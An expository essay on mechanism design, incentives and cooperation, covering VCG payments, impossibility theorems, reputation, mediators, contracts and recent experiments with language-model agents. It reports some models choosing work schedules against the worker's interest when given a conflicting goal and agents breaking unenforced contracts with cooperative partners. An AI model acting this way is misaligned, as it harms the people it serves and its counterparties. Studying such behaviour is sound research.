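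*How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2002) shows that if travel time on every road rises in a straight line with traffic, selfish drivers' average journey is at most 4/3 as long as the best possible average, whatever the network looks like. The two roads reach this limit, with selfish drivers averaging 60 minutes when 45 is possible. But there is no such limit if travel time can rise arbitrarily steeply with traffic. If the short road took 60 minutes multiplied by the tenth power of the share of drivers using it, selfish drivers would still need 60 minutes, while the best split would average about 17.

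The authority also has to know how drivers will respond. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) models a planner who doesn't know the agents' costs and must choose incentives that both steer the agents and reveal those costs. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), the planner revises the incentives every season after noisy observations of what the agents did. Planners can learn much this way if agents respond only to the current incentive, as the regret-minimization model assumes. But a haulage firm that knew the authority was learning might keep its lorries off the short road while the toll was low, so that the authority would conclude a low toll was enough.

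### When only the agents know their values

An authority can't see how much a resident would hate the noise from a new dock. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl are deciding whether to build one. After each pays a share of the building cost, Ann would gain 30, Bob would gain 20 and Carl would lose 40. The total is +10, so building the dock raises social welfare. If an organiser simply asks what the dock is worth to each of them, Ann can claim 1,000 and Carl can claim −1,000. If the organiser charges them what they claim, Ann will understate her value and hope that Bob pays.

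The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism avoids both problems. Its name comes from three economists, William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who developed it between 1961 and 1973. Everyone reports a value, and the organiser builds the dock if the reports add up to more than zero. Each person then pays for the loss that his or her presence causes the others. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, gives the general formula for the payment of agent *i*:

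payment = (the most the others could have had without *i*) − (what the others get from the chosen outcome)

where the organiser calculates both amounts from the others' reports.

| | Value of the dock | Others' best total without this person | Others' total with the dock | Payment | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | 0 (no dock) | −20 | 20 | 10 |
| Bob | 20 | 0 (no dock) | −10 | 10 | 10 |
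| Carl | −40 | 50 (dock) | 50 | 0 | −40 |

None of them can gain by lying. If Ann reports anything above 20, the organiser builds the dock and she pays 20. If she reports less than 20, he doesn't build it and she ends with 0 instead of 10. Bob is in the same position with a threshold of 10. Carl can stop the dock by claiming he would lose 60, but he would then have to pay the 50 that Ann and Bob would lose, which is worse than losing 40 from the dock.

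Honesty is also each agent's best choice in general, whatever the others report. An agent ends up with its own value plus the others' reported values, minus the most that the others could have had without it. Its report doesn't affect the amount subtracted, so the agent does best when the sum of its true value and the others' reported values is highest. The organiser chooses the outcome with the highest reported total, so an honest report leads it to maximise that sum. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that the "difference reward", which researchers use to train teams of computer programs, depends on the same property.

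### Carl's 40 and the missing 30

Carl loses 40 despite his honesty, and nobody compensates him. The organiser has also collected 30 from Ann and Bob. If the organiser destroys that money, Ann, Bob and Carl end with 10, 10 and −40, a total of −20, so as a group they would have been better off without the dock.

Handing the 30 back in equal shares gives Carl a reason to lie. If he claims he would lose 49, the organiser still builds the dock, but Ann now pays 29 and Bob 19, so Carl's refund rises from 10 to 16. The drivers on the toll road had no such opportunity, because one driver's toll changes her own refund by only a thousandth of that toll. Some later mechanisms return part of the money by basing each agent's refund only on what the others reported.

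The organiser could instead pay each person the total of what the others report, or charge them if that total is negative. Carl would get 50 and end with 10. Ann would pay 20 and Bob 10, and each would also end with 10. Everyone would have a reason to be honest and would be better off than without the dock, but somebody outside the group would have to put in the remaining 20.

| What the organiser does | Ann | Bob | Carl | Money left over |
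|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the payments | 10 | 10 | −40 | 30 |
| Shares them equally, if all are still honest | 20 | 20 | −30 | 0 |
| Pays each person the others' total | 10 | 10 | 10 | −20 |

*Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (2026) lists voluntary participation among the properties of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, meaning that an honest agent never ends up worse off for taking part. This is true of an auction, where a bidder who wins nothing pays nothing, but not of a decision whose outcome can harm someone, such as Carl, who would prefer that the others had never met.

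### What no set of rules can do

Three theorems show that better payments cannot remove the difficulty. The first, proved independently by Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, applies to groups that cannot use payments. It covers rules that pick one outcome from the agents' rankings without using chance. If at least three outcomes can win, such a rule can make honesty always every agent's best choice only if one agent is a dictator whose favourite always wins. The theorem assumes a finite number of agents, who may rank the outcomes in any order. It does not apply to Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, which uses payments and restricts preferences by assuming that everyone values money in the same way whatever the outcome.

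Groups can avoid the theorem's limits without payments if their preferences are simple enough. Suppose five fishing crews want seasons of 60, 80, 90, 120 and 200 days, and each prefers a season closer to its ideal. If they agree to use the middle figure, they get 90 days. The crew that wants 120 gains nothing by asking for 300, because the middle figure is still 90, and asking for fewer than 90 would only shorten the season. Each crew does best by being honest, but the crew that wanted 200 days gets no compensation for giving up 110 of them.

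In the late 1970s, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont studied groups that use payments, where agents may place any value on each outcome and care only about that value minus their payment. They showed that no mechanism for such groups can do all of the following at once: make honesty each agent's best choice whatever the others report, always choose the outcome with the highest total value, and have payments that always add up to zero. In the example of Ann and Bob, the payments added up to 30. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that payments can add up to zero if honesty only has to be best on average, provided that agents share beliefs about one another's values and those values are independent. But under their mechanism, some agents may expect to lose and would stay out if they could.

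Roger Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that voluntary participation is a problem even for two people and one object. The seller and the buyer each know privately what the object is worth to them. Their values are independent and come from continuous ranges that overlap, so neither can be sure that a trade makes sense. Then no mechanism can have them trade exactly when the buyer values the object more, leave both willing to take part once they know their own values, and do without outside money. This holds even if honesty only has to be best on average. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, the best mechanism has them trade only when the buyer's value is at least 25 higher, and they lose about 16 per cent of the possible gain.

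So a group cannot in general have truthfulness, efficiency, a balanced budget and voluntary participation all at once. It has to choose which to give up, and states usually give up voluntary participation. A government can build a reservoir, for example, without offering the farmers in the valley enough to make them agree. Small, well-informed groups may not have to give any of them up, since the theorems apply only when values are private. If everyone knew that Carl would lose 40, Ann and Bob could pay him 41 between them and each still come out ahead.

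### Lying together

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, honesty is best for an agent acting alone, but two agents can gain by coordinating false reports. If Ann and Bob each report 100, the dock would still go ahead if either report were removed, so neither causes the others a loss. Neither therefore pays, and they keep the full 30 and 20.

This only saves them money, but collusion can also produce the wrong decision. Suppose the dock would cost Carl 100, so that building it would leave the group 50 worse off. If Ann and Bob each report 200, the organiser builds it anyway and they still pay nothing. Ann takes a risk, because if Bob reports his true value of 20, she owes 80 and ends up 50 worse off than without the dock. But Bob gains nothing by reporting honestly. Stanford's chapter notes that the mechanism is also vulnerable to fake identities. If Ann can register under two names,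 she can report 200 under each and doesn't have to trust anybody.

### Do artificial agents notice that honesty pays?

All these results assume that agents find their best choice, which people often fail to do. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins the item and pays the second-highest bid. This is Vickrey-Clarke-Groves with a single item, since the winner pays what the runner-up would have gained from it. If an item is worth 10 to a bidder and the best rival bid is 7, any bid above 7 wins the item for 7, and any bid below 7 forgoes a gain of 3. Bidders therefore do best to bid their true values, yet people in laboratory experiments tend to bid more.

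Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran such auctions with four older language models, chosen because they still made mistakes. With values between 0 and 49, the models bid too little, by an average of 0.5 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 5.3 for Gemma 3. The researchers then raised the price step by step and asked each model only whether to stay in. The rules for who won and what they paid stayed the same, but Gemma's average error fell to 0.3. More capable models already bid close to honestly, so the format made less difference for them.

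*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on mechanisms that match applicants to places at schools, nurseries or firms. Under deferred acceptance, schools provisionally hold their preferred applicants while the rest apply to their next choices, and applicants do best to report their true rankings. The models did so 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent for people in a similar experiment. Under another mechanism that also makes honesty the best choice, Gemini was honest less often, mostly between 70 and 90 per cent of the time, so a proof that honesty is best does not guarantee that an agent will be honest. The models also misreported often under the Boston mechanism, which fills places on the basis of first choices and so can reward a false ranking. Many of those who lied got a place they liked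 at least as much as the one they would have got by being honest, sometimes leaving another applicant worse off. If these models are typical, an organiser who chooses a mechanism that can reward false rankings should expect artificial agents to submit them.

### Letting a program find the tax

When a problem is too complicated for a formula, researchers can have a program search for good incentives in a simulation. In *The AI Economist* (2020), by Stephan Zheng and colleagues, simulated workers gathered materials, traded and built houses while a program learned to set tax rates by trial and error. Its taxes did 16 per cent better on a combined measure of equality and productivity than those from Emmanuel Saez's formula, which sets rates partly by how much less people earn when they are taxed more. The workers were learning too, and some cut their tax by alternating between high and low incomes.

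*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced both the workers and the planner with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each of 100 workers had an invented biography and a skill level drawn from American census data, and chose how many hours to work. The planner adjusted the rates in seven tax brackets, and the simulation divided the revenue equally among everyone. The planner reached 90 per cent of the best attainable welfare when the workers had 128 steps to adjust to each new schedule, but only 62 per cent when they had eight.

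Social welfare was 93 per cent higher under the planner's taxes than under actual American rates. Karten and his colleagues say in their abstract that the planner improves on Saez, but they got a larger gain, 114 per cent, from a Saez-style search that started from the planner's rates. Neither figure is much of a guide to real taxes. Social welfare here was a weighted sum in which higher earners' utility counted for less, and workers also lost utility when the rates clashed with the opinions in their biographies. Some of the gain therefore comes from the choice of measure.

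The power to tax, which can make giving way worthwhile for everyone, can also be used to make one agent give way for the benefit of the rest. When the workers elected the planner, they could use taxes against one another. In a run with three workers, two kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up with about 25 per cent less utility than they had.

*Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) describes a different problem, which arises when an AI agent decides how much a person works. Someone who chooses her own hours stops when another hour is no longer worth it, so she hardly minds if a small tax rise leads her to work slightly less. If an agent has been giving her too much work, the same reduction helps her, and if it has been giving her too little, the reduction hurts her. A tax authority that judged its rates only by how income responded could not tell these cases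 apart, because income falls by the same amount in each. In the paper's experiment, five AI systems chose among work schedules, and all of them picked the best one for the worker in every run when that was their only goal. When they also had a conflicting goal, Claude mostly still picked the best schedule, while GLM mostly picked schedules with lower incomes and GPT-mini mostly picked ones with higher incomes.

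A designer who controls how agents learn can change their rewards directly instead of taxing what they earn. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, used a simulated orchard where apples grow back faster if more are left on the tree. They recorded 500 episodes of two agents moving at random and scored how well each group coped when some apples vanished. The score combined consumption, apples left, inequality and time without food. A program then worked out a reward that would have been higher in the episodes that scored better. They trained new agents on both this shared reward and a reward for eating apples.

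These agents ate the last apple in 13.2 per cent of episodes, and ate more apples overall than agents trained by any of the other methods. In a larger orchard with four agents, they ate the last apple in 6 episodes out of 50, compared with 25 out of 50 for agents rewarded only for eating. Their advantage in resilience, which the method was meant to improve, was not statistically significant in the larger orchard. The best version also depended on six features of the orchard, such as the number of apples left, that the researchers had picked by hand. The program learned how much weight to give each feature, but people had already decided what counted as a good episode.

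### What the incentives cost

A tax or reward is worthwhile only if it achieves more than it costs to run. Most earlier models minimised the cost of reaching a given level of cooperation. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) instead adds up everyone's payoffs and subtracts what the institution spends. In its model, agents tend to copy others who are doing better, and cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff but raises someone else's by more.

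The best reward is provably either nothing or close to the amount that just cancels the disadvantage of cooperating, provided agents respond strongly to differences in payoff. For example, in a group of 100 agents where cooperating costs 1 and gives another agent 2, a cooperator is about 1.02 worse off than a free rider. If 80% of what the institution spends reaches the cooperator, it must spend about 1.28 on her to make up the difference. About 0.26 of this is lost, but her cooperation adds 1 to the group's total, so the group still gains about 0.74. A larger reward would produce more cooperation but also more waste, so an institution that aims for near-universal cooperation can spend more than the amount that maximizes welfare.

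Penalties do worse than rewards in this model, because the institution pays to impose them and the free rider's loss benefits nobody. The best penalty was often zero, and the researchers found a case where punishing was worthwhile only when they made the benefit of cooperating 25 times its cost. If a unit of spending changes an agent's payoff by the same amount whether it is used to reward or to punish, rewards do better under their formula in a group of 100, even if that amount is as low as 0.09.

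I think this overstates the case for rewards, because the model counts welfare only while the group contains both cooperators and free riders. When everyone cooperates, rewards cost the most because the institution has to pay everybody, while a threat of punishment costs nothing because there is nobody to punish. Rewards probably suit groups where some free riding will always continue, and penalties groups that can reach full cooperation and stay there, as Fehr and Gächter's partners nearly did.

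## Can agents bind themselves in advance?

The taxes and rewards described so far depend on an authority that can collect money or pay it out. Agents without such an authority can still make cheating less rewarding if they act before they are tempted. They can keep dealing with the same partner, let strangers see their records, hand their decisions to a third party, or sign a contract.

The prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma with two players and two choices, is simple enough to show how each arrangement works. In the table, the first number is what the player gets and the second is what the other player gets. Defecting means refusing to cooperate.

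| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players who meet once both defect and get 1 each instead of 2.

### Meeting again

Suppose that after every round there is a chance δ that the same two players will play another. Both use a strategy called grim trigger: they cooperate until somebody defects, then defect in every later round. The second round happens with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on, so a player who keeps cooperating can expect

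2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ)

If she defects now, she gets 3 points in this round and 1 in each later one:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least one half. By defecting, she gains one point now and loses one in every later round, so she should cooperate if the expected number of later rounds is at least one. When δ is one half, that number is exactly one.

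The threat is believable because once both players are defecting, neither gains by being the first to stop. But it works only if the players don't know when the game will end. If they know that round ten is the last, they have nothing to lose by defecting in it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Under grim trigger, a single mistake ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, is more forgiving, and it did very well in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980. A player who defects once against it and then goes back to cooperating gets 3 and then 0, instead of the 2 and 2 she would have got by cooperating both times. With these payoffs, she again does at least as well by cooperating throughout if δ is at least one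 half.

The four-player public goods game has the same threshold. A free rider gets 44 once and 20 in every later round, instead of 32 each time, so she gains 12 now and loses 12 per round afterwards. With a thousand players and the same multiplier, the threshold rises only to about 0.62. But cooperation then depends on the threat that 999 people will stop contributing because one person did, which is hard to believe and would be ruinous if somebody made a mistake.

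### Whom did she refuse?

When partners change every round, a victim may never meet the cheat again, so other people have to punish him. They can do this by refusing to help him, if they know his record. Theorists call this indirect reciprocity.

The simplest way to keep records, known as image scoring, counts helping as good and refusing as bad. Suppose Omar never helps anyone, and Nadia refuses to help him. Nadia gets a bad mark for doing what the system needs her to do. Petra, who meets her next, may refuse to help her because of that mark. A selfish Nadia would therefore help Omar to protect her reputation, and Omar would lose nothing by refusing others. Petra needs to know whom Nadia refused. Under what *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) calls second-order assessment, someone who refuses to help a person with a bad reputation keeps her own good one.

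*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) counts 4,096 ways to combine a rule for judging people with a rule for acting on those judgements, when judges can consider the act and both parties' reputations. Only eight of these, known as the leading eight, keep a cooperative population stable against every newcomer who acts by a different rule.

The classic results assume that everyone sees the same events and judges them without error. *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* (2013) points out that the successful rules may collapse without these conditions. If Petra has never heard of Omar's refusals, she thinks Nadia's refusal to help him is selfish, so she refuses to help Nadia. People who know about Omar will then think badly of Petra, and the disagreement spreads.

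### Handing over the decision

A mediator is a third party that acts only for the players who ask it to. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such mediators in 2009. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator could publish a plan to cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and to defect for the delegating player if only one does. The table shows what a player gets.

| | Other delegates | Other cooperates without delegating | Other defects without delegating |
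|---|---|---|---|
| Player delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Player cooperates without delegating | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Player defects without delegating | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than either alternative, and it is better than both if the other player also delegates. The mediator pays nobody and has no power over a player who does not delegate. It lets each player cooperate only if the other does, which neither can do alone when they move at the same time.

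Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that in any symmetric game, where all players are in the same position, some such plan maximises social welfare and gives each player reason to delegate if the others do (reported in Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023, *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). In the earlier example of the two roads, if all 1,000 drivers delegated to a navigation service, it could send a random half of them down the wide road each morning, and everyone would average 45 minutes. If one driver left, the service could send all the others down the short road, and the leaver's trip would take 60 minutes by either road. However, a driver who still refused to delegate would add 15 minutes a day to everyone else's trip. Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in the harder problem of finding plans that also hold when several players might leave together.

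### Paying one another

Players can also agree to change the payoffs. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) gives the example of a contract that transfers 1.5 points from a player who defects to one who cooperates. This contract changes the prisoner's dilemma as follows:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Player defects | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

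Under the contract, cooperating brings a player half a point more than defecting, whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 point for defecting would also make cooperating the better choice. Both players should sign, since each can expect 2 points with the contract and 1 without it, and neither has to pay if both cooperate.

In the general version, one agent proposes a contract setting payments that depend on what happens in the game, and any other agent can veto it. If all accept, the payments are made automatically. Christoffersen and his colleagues proved that if agents can observe everything and may propose any contract, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the total payoff. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is one in which no agent would gain by changing its plan at any point, even after an unexpected move.

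They then trained groups of two, four and eight agents by trial and error in five games. In one, apples grew only if somebody cleaned a river, and cleaning earned nothing, so the contract made the other agents give the cleaner points for each piece of rubbish it cleared. In another, an ambulance lost 100 points for every moment of delay, while the cars in front of it lost 1. A car would have lost points by slowing down to let the ambulance through, but a contract let the ambulance give it points in return. With a training method designed for contracts, the agents got a higher total than selfish agents without contracts in every case but one, where two agents had so much room that they hardly competed for apples. Letting agents give points away without a contract worked less well, because a selfish agent has no reason to give unless it has committed to doing so.

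The gains may be shared very unequally. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer may demand points from the other as a condition of the contract. The other will accept anything that leaves her at least the 1 point she would get without a contract, so the proposer can keep almost 3 of the 4 points. Letting several agents make proposals doesn't solve this, because contracts are then no longer guaranteed to produce the highest total. An agent may use one contract to strengthen its position before the next.

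An *assurance contract* binds its signatories only if enough people sign. Suppose a well would cost 500 and be worth 80 to each of ten neighbours. If they each pledge 50 on condition that all ten sign, signing carries no risk and refusing means giving up a gain of 30. If the contract needs only eight signatures at 62.50 each, a signatory gains 17.50, but anyone who stays out gets the well free. Requiring everyone to sign prevents this free riding, but it also lets a single neighbour block the well. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed that an entrepreneur pay the signatories if too few people sign and earn a profit if enough do, so that even someone who expects the scheme to fail gains by signing.

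### Six models and four dilemmas

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models use repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. The six models, all from 2024 and 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and replaced the action names with labels such as A0.

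The games included the prisoner's dilemma above and a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If they name the same number, both get it. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2, so each wants to name slightly less than the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to hand over more money to invest, and the other decides whether to share the proceeds.

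Under repetition and reputation, each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, and the models saw the last three rounds. Reputation came in two versions, one showing only the partner's own past games and the other also showing the games of the partner's earlier partners. For mediators and contracts, each model wrote a proposal, and the players voted and then played under the winning proposal.

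The table shows how much of the possible gain the models achieved. A score of 0 per cent means they earned what they would have if all had defected, and 100 per cent what they would have if all had cooperated.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After better scorers displaced others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
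| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's games only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | not tested |
| Reputation, longer chain of records | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | not tested |
| Mediators | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracts had their largest lead over mediators in the public goods game. There, 94 per cent of the contracts the models proposed made contributing at least as good as free riding, whatever the others did. The group needed only one good proposal, because the players could vote for it. Mediators did worse partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote. GPT-4o sometimes worked out which action was best and then chose at random to stay unpredictable.

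Some results were very unequal, which the averages don't show. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude earned 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. Qwen earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 that each player gets when all contribute. Claude's result varied widely between repetitions, so its average is only a rough estimate, but a contract can leave a generous or careless signatory worse off than it would have been without one.

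The last column shows what the researchers calculated would happen if users kept moving from worse-scoring models to better-scoring ones. They started with equal shares of all six models and adjusted the shares 1,000 times. Without a mechanism, the more cooperative GPT-4o disappeared and the remaining gain shrank to 2 per cent. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the models that defected or failed to delegate tended to earn less and lose share, so cooperation remained almost complete. In one case, Qwen fell from the second-best score to the second-worst, probably because the models it had profited from were disappearing.

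This is encouraging because it suggests that competition need not erode cooperation if the rules reward cooperation. But the result was calculated from games already played, and none of the models changed its behaviour. In a population under real competitive pressure, an agent might learn to exploit the contracts.

### What went wrong with reputation

Much of the damage came in the first round, when no model had a record. Apart from the two Gemini versions, the models free rode or undercut 50 to 100 per cent of the time in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, so many of them started with a bad reputation. Models whose partner had defected in the previous round defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time, so they could rarely have excused a justified refusal. Good behaviour did not reliably repair a reputation either, as the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated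 than with partners who had no record.

The version that gave the agents more information did worse, although in theory it should do better. Longer records seem to have confused them, and shorter histories tended to help. The agents also tended to cooperate more when another round was less likely, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

The test was also harder than the theory assumes. Each model had to interpret the raw records alone, with no shared rule about which refusals to excuse. The rule in Tewolde and his colleagues' proof for reputation needs the complete history, because whether a refusal was justified depends on whether the other player's earlier refusal was justified, and so on back to the first round. Three rounds are not enough to work this out. The experiment is therefore little evidence of how models would behave under a published norm with clear labels, a question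 the researchers left for later work.

Reputation did much better in a stag hunt run as a check. The models averaged 4.96 points out of 5 when they saw only the partner's own games, compared with 3.67 with no mechanism and 4.33 with contracts. Records may have helped the models trust one another, because in a stag hunt nobody gains by letting down a partner who cooperates.

### Who makes the agreement stick?

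In CoopEval, software applied the winning contract to the scores, so no signatory could refuse to pay. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) did not enforce the contracts. Two language-model agents negotiated a catering contract, then made payments and deliveries over several weeks while prices changed and food spoiled. Agents broke their agreements with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 per cent of episodes, and still did so when the contracts were easier to fulfil. Direct instructions or institutional incentives against cheating reduced this to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, but agents then earned substantially less because breaking the contract had been profitable.

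Even an enforced contract can fail if it is too much trouble to use. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a market in which 18 agents running DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent could cheat by taking goods without delivering its own, and the researchers gradually added up to 16 programs that always cheated. Over 200 rounds, honest agents earned an average of 1,209 when they could only talk, 1,105 when they could also see reputation scores, and 1,130 with contracts. They earned 1,556 with a mediator that guaranteed delivery if both sides delegated to it.

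Contracts did well in CoopEval and badly in the market, probably because the two studies set them up differently. Players in CoopEval adopted one contract for the whole game, while agents in the market had to propose and sign a separate contract for each deal. Many declined because they saw the penalty clause as a risk. A party that broke a contract owed 6 points, yet parties broke 21 per cent of the signed contracts that came due. The cheating programs may account for some of these breaches. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts and 12,563 without them. The ranking comes from one run of each version with one model, so it could easily change.

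Contracts that compensate somebody also need a payoff that can be transferred. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) uses a board game in which players spend coloured chips to reach a goal. On some boards, one player can reach it alone and finish with 70 points, while the other scores nothing without help. If the weaker player needs one chip and the stronger player gives it to her, his score falls to 65 and hers rises to 75. A contract that transfers 10 of her points to him leaves him with 75 and her with 65, so both gain. The researchers found that contracts the agents negotiated themselves could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved. Points are easy to transfer, but as Tewolde and colleagues note, an object with sentimental value may be worth much less to the recipient than to the giver.

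### What agreement cannot secure

Tewolde and his colleagues prove that if every player prefers an outcome to some Nash equilibrium of a game, a mediator or a contract can make that outcome a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Repetition or a full reputation system can do the same if another round is likely enough.

Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism in the study, even when the mechanism makes a good outcome possible. If everybody else ignores the mediator or rejects the contract, one willing player can't change the result, and a player whose partner will always defect should defect too. Agents therefore still need a reason to expect others to take part, much as the hunters did. The contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues avoid this problem in theory, but their method lets the proposer take the whole gain.

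The theorem also doesn't cover outcomes that leave even one player worse off. In the version of the public goods game where the fourth player contributes 20 tokens and gets no share, the group cannot make her contribute by threatening to stop cooperating, because she would keep her 20 tokens if it did. She also would not delegate to a mediator that would contribute them for her. A contract that compensated her could persuade her, but her sacrifice would then be repaid. To make her contribute without compensation, the group would need some power over her that she had not agreed to, such as a planner's power to tax her.

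Contracts can fall short even when everyone stands to gain, because nobody can foresee everything a contract should cover. Ng and Shen cite a proof by Huang and colleagues (2026) that when contracts are incomplete in this way, no mechanism can fully close the gap between what selfish agents do and what would be best for the group. Agents that give some weight to the group's welfare can close it.

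## Can agents be built to care about the group?

Taxes, contracts and penalties change what an agent gets for its actions without changing its aims. The designer of an artificial agent can also change its aims by choosing what its training rewards. An agent that counts other agents' gains among its own may contribute to the common good without a tax or a contract.

### How much an agent has to care

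A prosocial weight is the weight that an agent's objective gives to other agents' payoffs relative to its own. Suppose a player in the four-player public goods game tries to maximise her own tokens plus *w* times the tokens of each other player. When she contributes a token, she loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 between them, so her objective changes by

−0.6 + 1.2w

This is positive if *w* is more than one half, in which case she contributes everything, whatever the others do. If all four players are like her, each ends with 32 tokens.

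The size of the group makes little difference. With *n* players and a multiplier of *m*, the weight an agent gives to every other player's payoff must exceed (n − m) / (m(n − 1)), or about 0.62 for a thousand players and a multiplier of 1.6. Olson's argument about large groups relied on each member's share of the benefit shrinking as the group grows, but an agent that also counts the others' shares still takes nearly all of the benefit into account. The same thresholds apply to the chance of another round in the repeated game, so caring half as much about every other player as about oneself works as well as an even chance of playing again.

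A prosocial weight can also lead an agent to make sacrifices that nobody repays. In the version of the game where the fourth player gets no share of the pool, contributing her 20 tokens gives the other three players 32 in total. She will still contribute if her weight on their payoffs is above 0.625.

### The lone contributor

An agent that cares about the group can lose out when the others don't. If one player with a weight of 0.6 plays with three selfish ones, she ends with 8 tokens and they end with 28 each. Giving still serves her own objective better, scoring 58.4 against 56 for keeping. But it leaves her 12 tokens worse off and each of the others 8 better off, and they have no reason to follow her example.

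Selfish agents can also take advantage of another agent's generosity. In the example of the ten neighbours, a well costs 500 and is worth 80 to each of them. If one neighbour gives each of the others' benefits more than 0.58 times the weight she gives her own, she would rather pay for the whole well than go without it. Once the other nine know this, they have no reason to agree to share the cost, which would have left everyone 30 better off. She builds the well alone and is personally 420 worse off.

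Competition makes this harder still, because if users switch to whichever agents earn most, they will drop the generous ones. GPT-4o, the most cooperative model without a mechanism, similarly disappeared in the calculation by Tewolde and colleagues. An unconditional weight is therefore safest when one designer controls every agent in the group, or when something else protects the agents that have it.

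### Sharing what everyone earns

One form of protection is to make the agents share their actual earnings. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, have the agents sign a contract before they play. Each keeps a proportion *s* of what it earns and divides the rest equally among the others, so in a group of *n* it ends with

s × (its own earnings) + (1 − s) / (n − 1) × (the others' total earnings)

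In the four-player game, contributing a token changes this amount by −0.6s + 0.4(1 − s), which equals 0.4 − s. Players will therefore contribute if each keeps less than 40 per cent of what she earns. At exactly 40 per cent, she receives 20 per cent of each other player's earnings, so their tokens count half as much to her as her own. A prosocial weight of one half gives the same ratio, but here players actually transfer tokens. If three signatories free ride, the lone contributor ends with 20 tokens instead of 8, and the free riders end with 24 each instead of 28.

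Willis and colleagues measure how severe a dilemma is by the largest proportion of their earnings that agents can keep if everyone is to cooperate. They also show that sharing with everybody can be wasteful. Suppose three agents stand in a ring, and each can either take 1 for itself or give 3 to the next agent. Under equal sharing, they can keep at most three-fifths of their earnings. If each agent shares only with the one whose choice affects it, they can keep three-quarters. A later paper, *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), extends the measure to simulated games with many steps.

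The method needs a binding contract and earnings that everyone values equally. Agents may also refuse to sign. In the game of chicken, two agents get 3 each if both give way and nothing if neither does. If only one gives way, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. An agent that is sure its partner will give way expects 4 without the contract and 3 with it, so it won't sign. Its partner then gets 1 instead of 3, so being known to be accommodating again leads to a worse deal.

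Some groups also need only a few of their members to act. Equal sharing can make everyone want the same total, but it doesn't determine which members should make the sacrifice.

### Disliking inequality

Ernst Fehr and the economist Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that many people dislike unequal results, whether they are behind or ahead. In their model, a player subtracts from her payoff one penalty for the average amount by which others are ahead of her and another for the average amount by which she is ahead of them.

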